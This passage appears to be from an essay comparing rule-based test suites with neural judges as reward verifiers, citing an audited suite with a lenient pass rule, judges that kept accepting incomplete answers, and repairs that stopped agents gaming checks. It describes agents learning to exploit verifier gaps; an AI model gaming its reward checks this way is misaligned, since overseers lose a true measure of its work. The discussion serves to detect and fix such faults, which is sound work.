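People can read a rule, find the error and correct it, whereas correcting a neural judge usually means retraining it or changing its instructions and hoping that nothing else gets worse. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an automatic test suite with a rule that awarded full marks for passing 90 per cent of cases, which let through a circuit design that had failed one case in 13. Reading the rule was enough to see the fault. The same audit found 28 defects in the suite, and all but one of the resulting discrepancies were first blamed on the model.

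Developers can also look for such faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends generating many test answers and examining those on which a strict and a permissive version of the verifier disagree.

The opposing argument is that a fixed rule may be easier to learn. Zhang notes that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake, while random errors tend to average out. An agent that can read the rule may not need to search for its gaps.

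Neural judges are open to the same objection, because their errors are not random either. GPT-4o-mini kept accepting the same kinds of incomplete answer throughout Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs. Neural judges can sometimes be patched too. In *Gaia2*, an additional check on the style of the agent's actions stopped the gaming. A readable rule still lets people see what they are repairing, but this helps only if someone examines what the rule passes and corrects it faster than the agent learns to exploit its errors.

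Which errors a repair removes matters as much as how many. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, repairs that removed the same number of wrong acceptances led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The better repairs targeted wrong answers that the network already gave to many problems, so whoever maintains a store should start with the bad actions that its agent proposes in the most situations.
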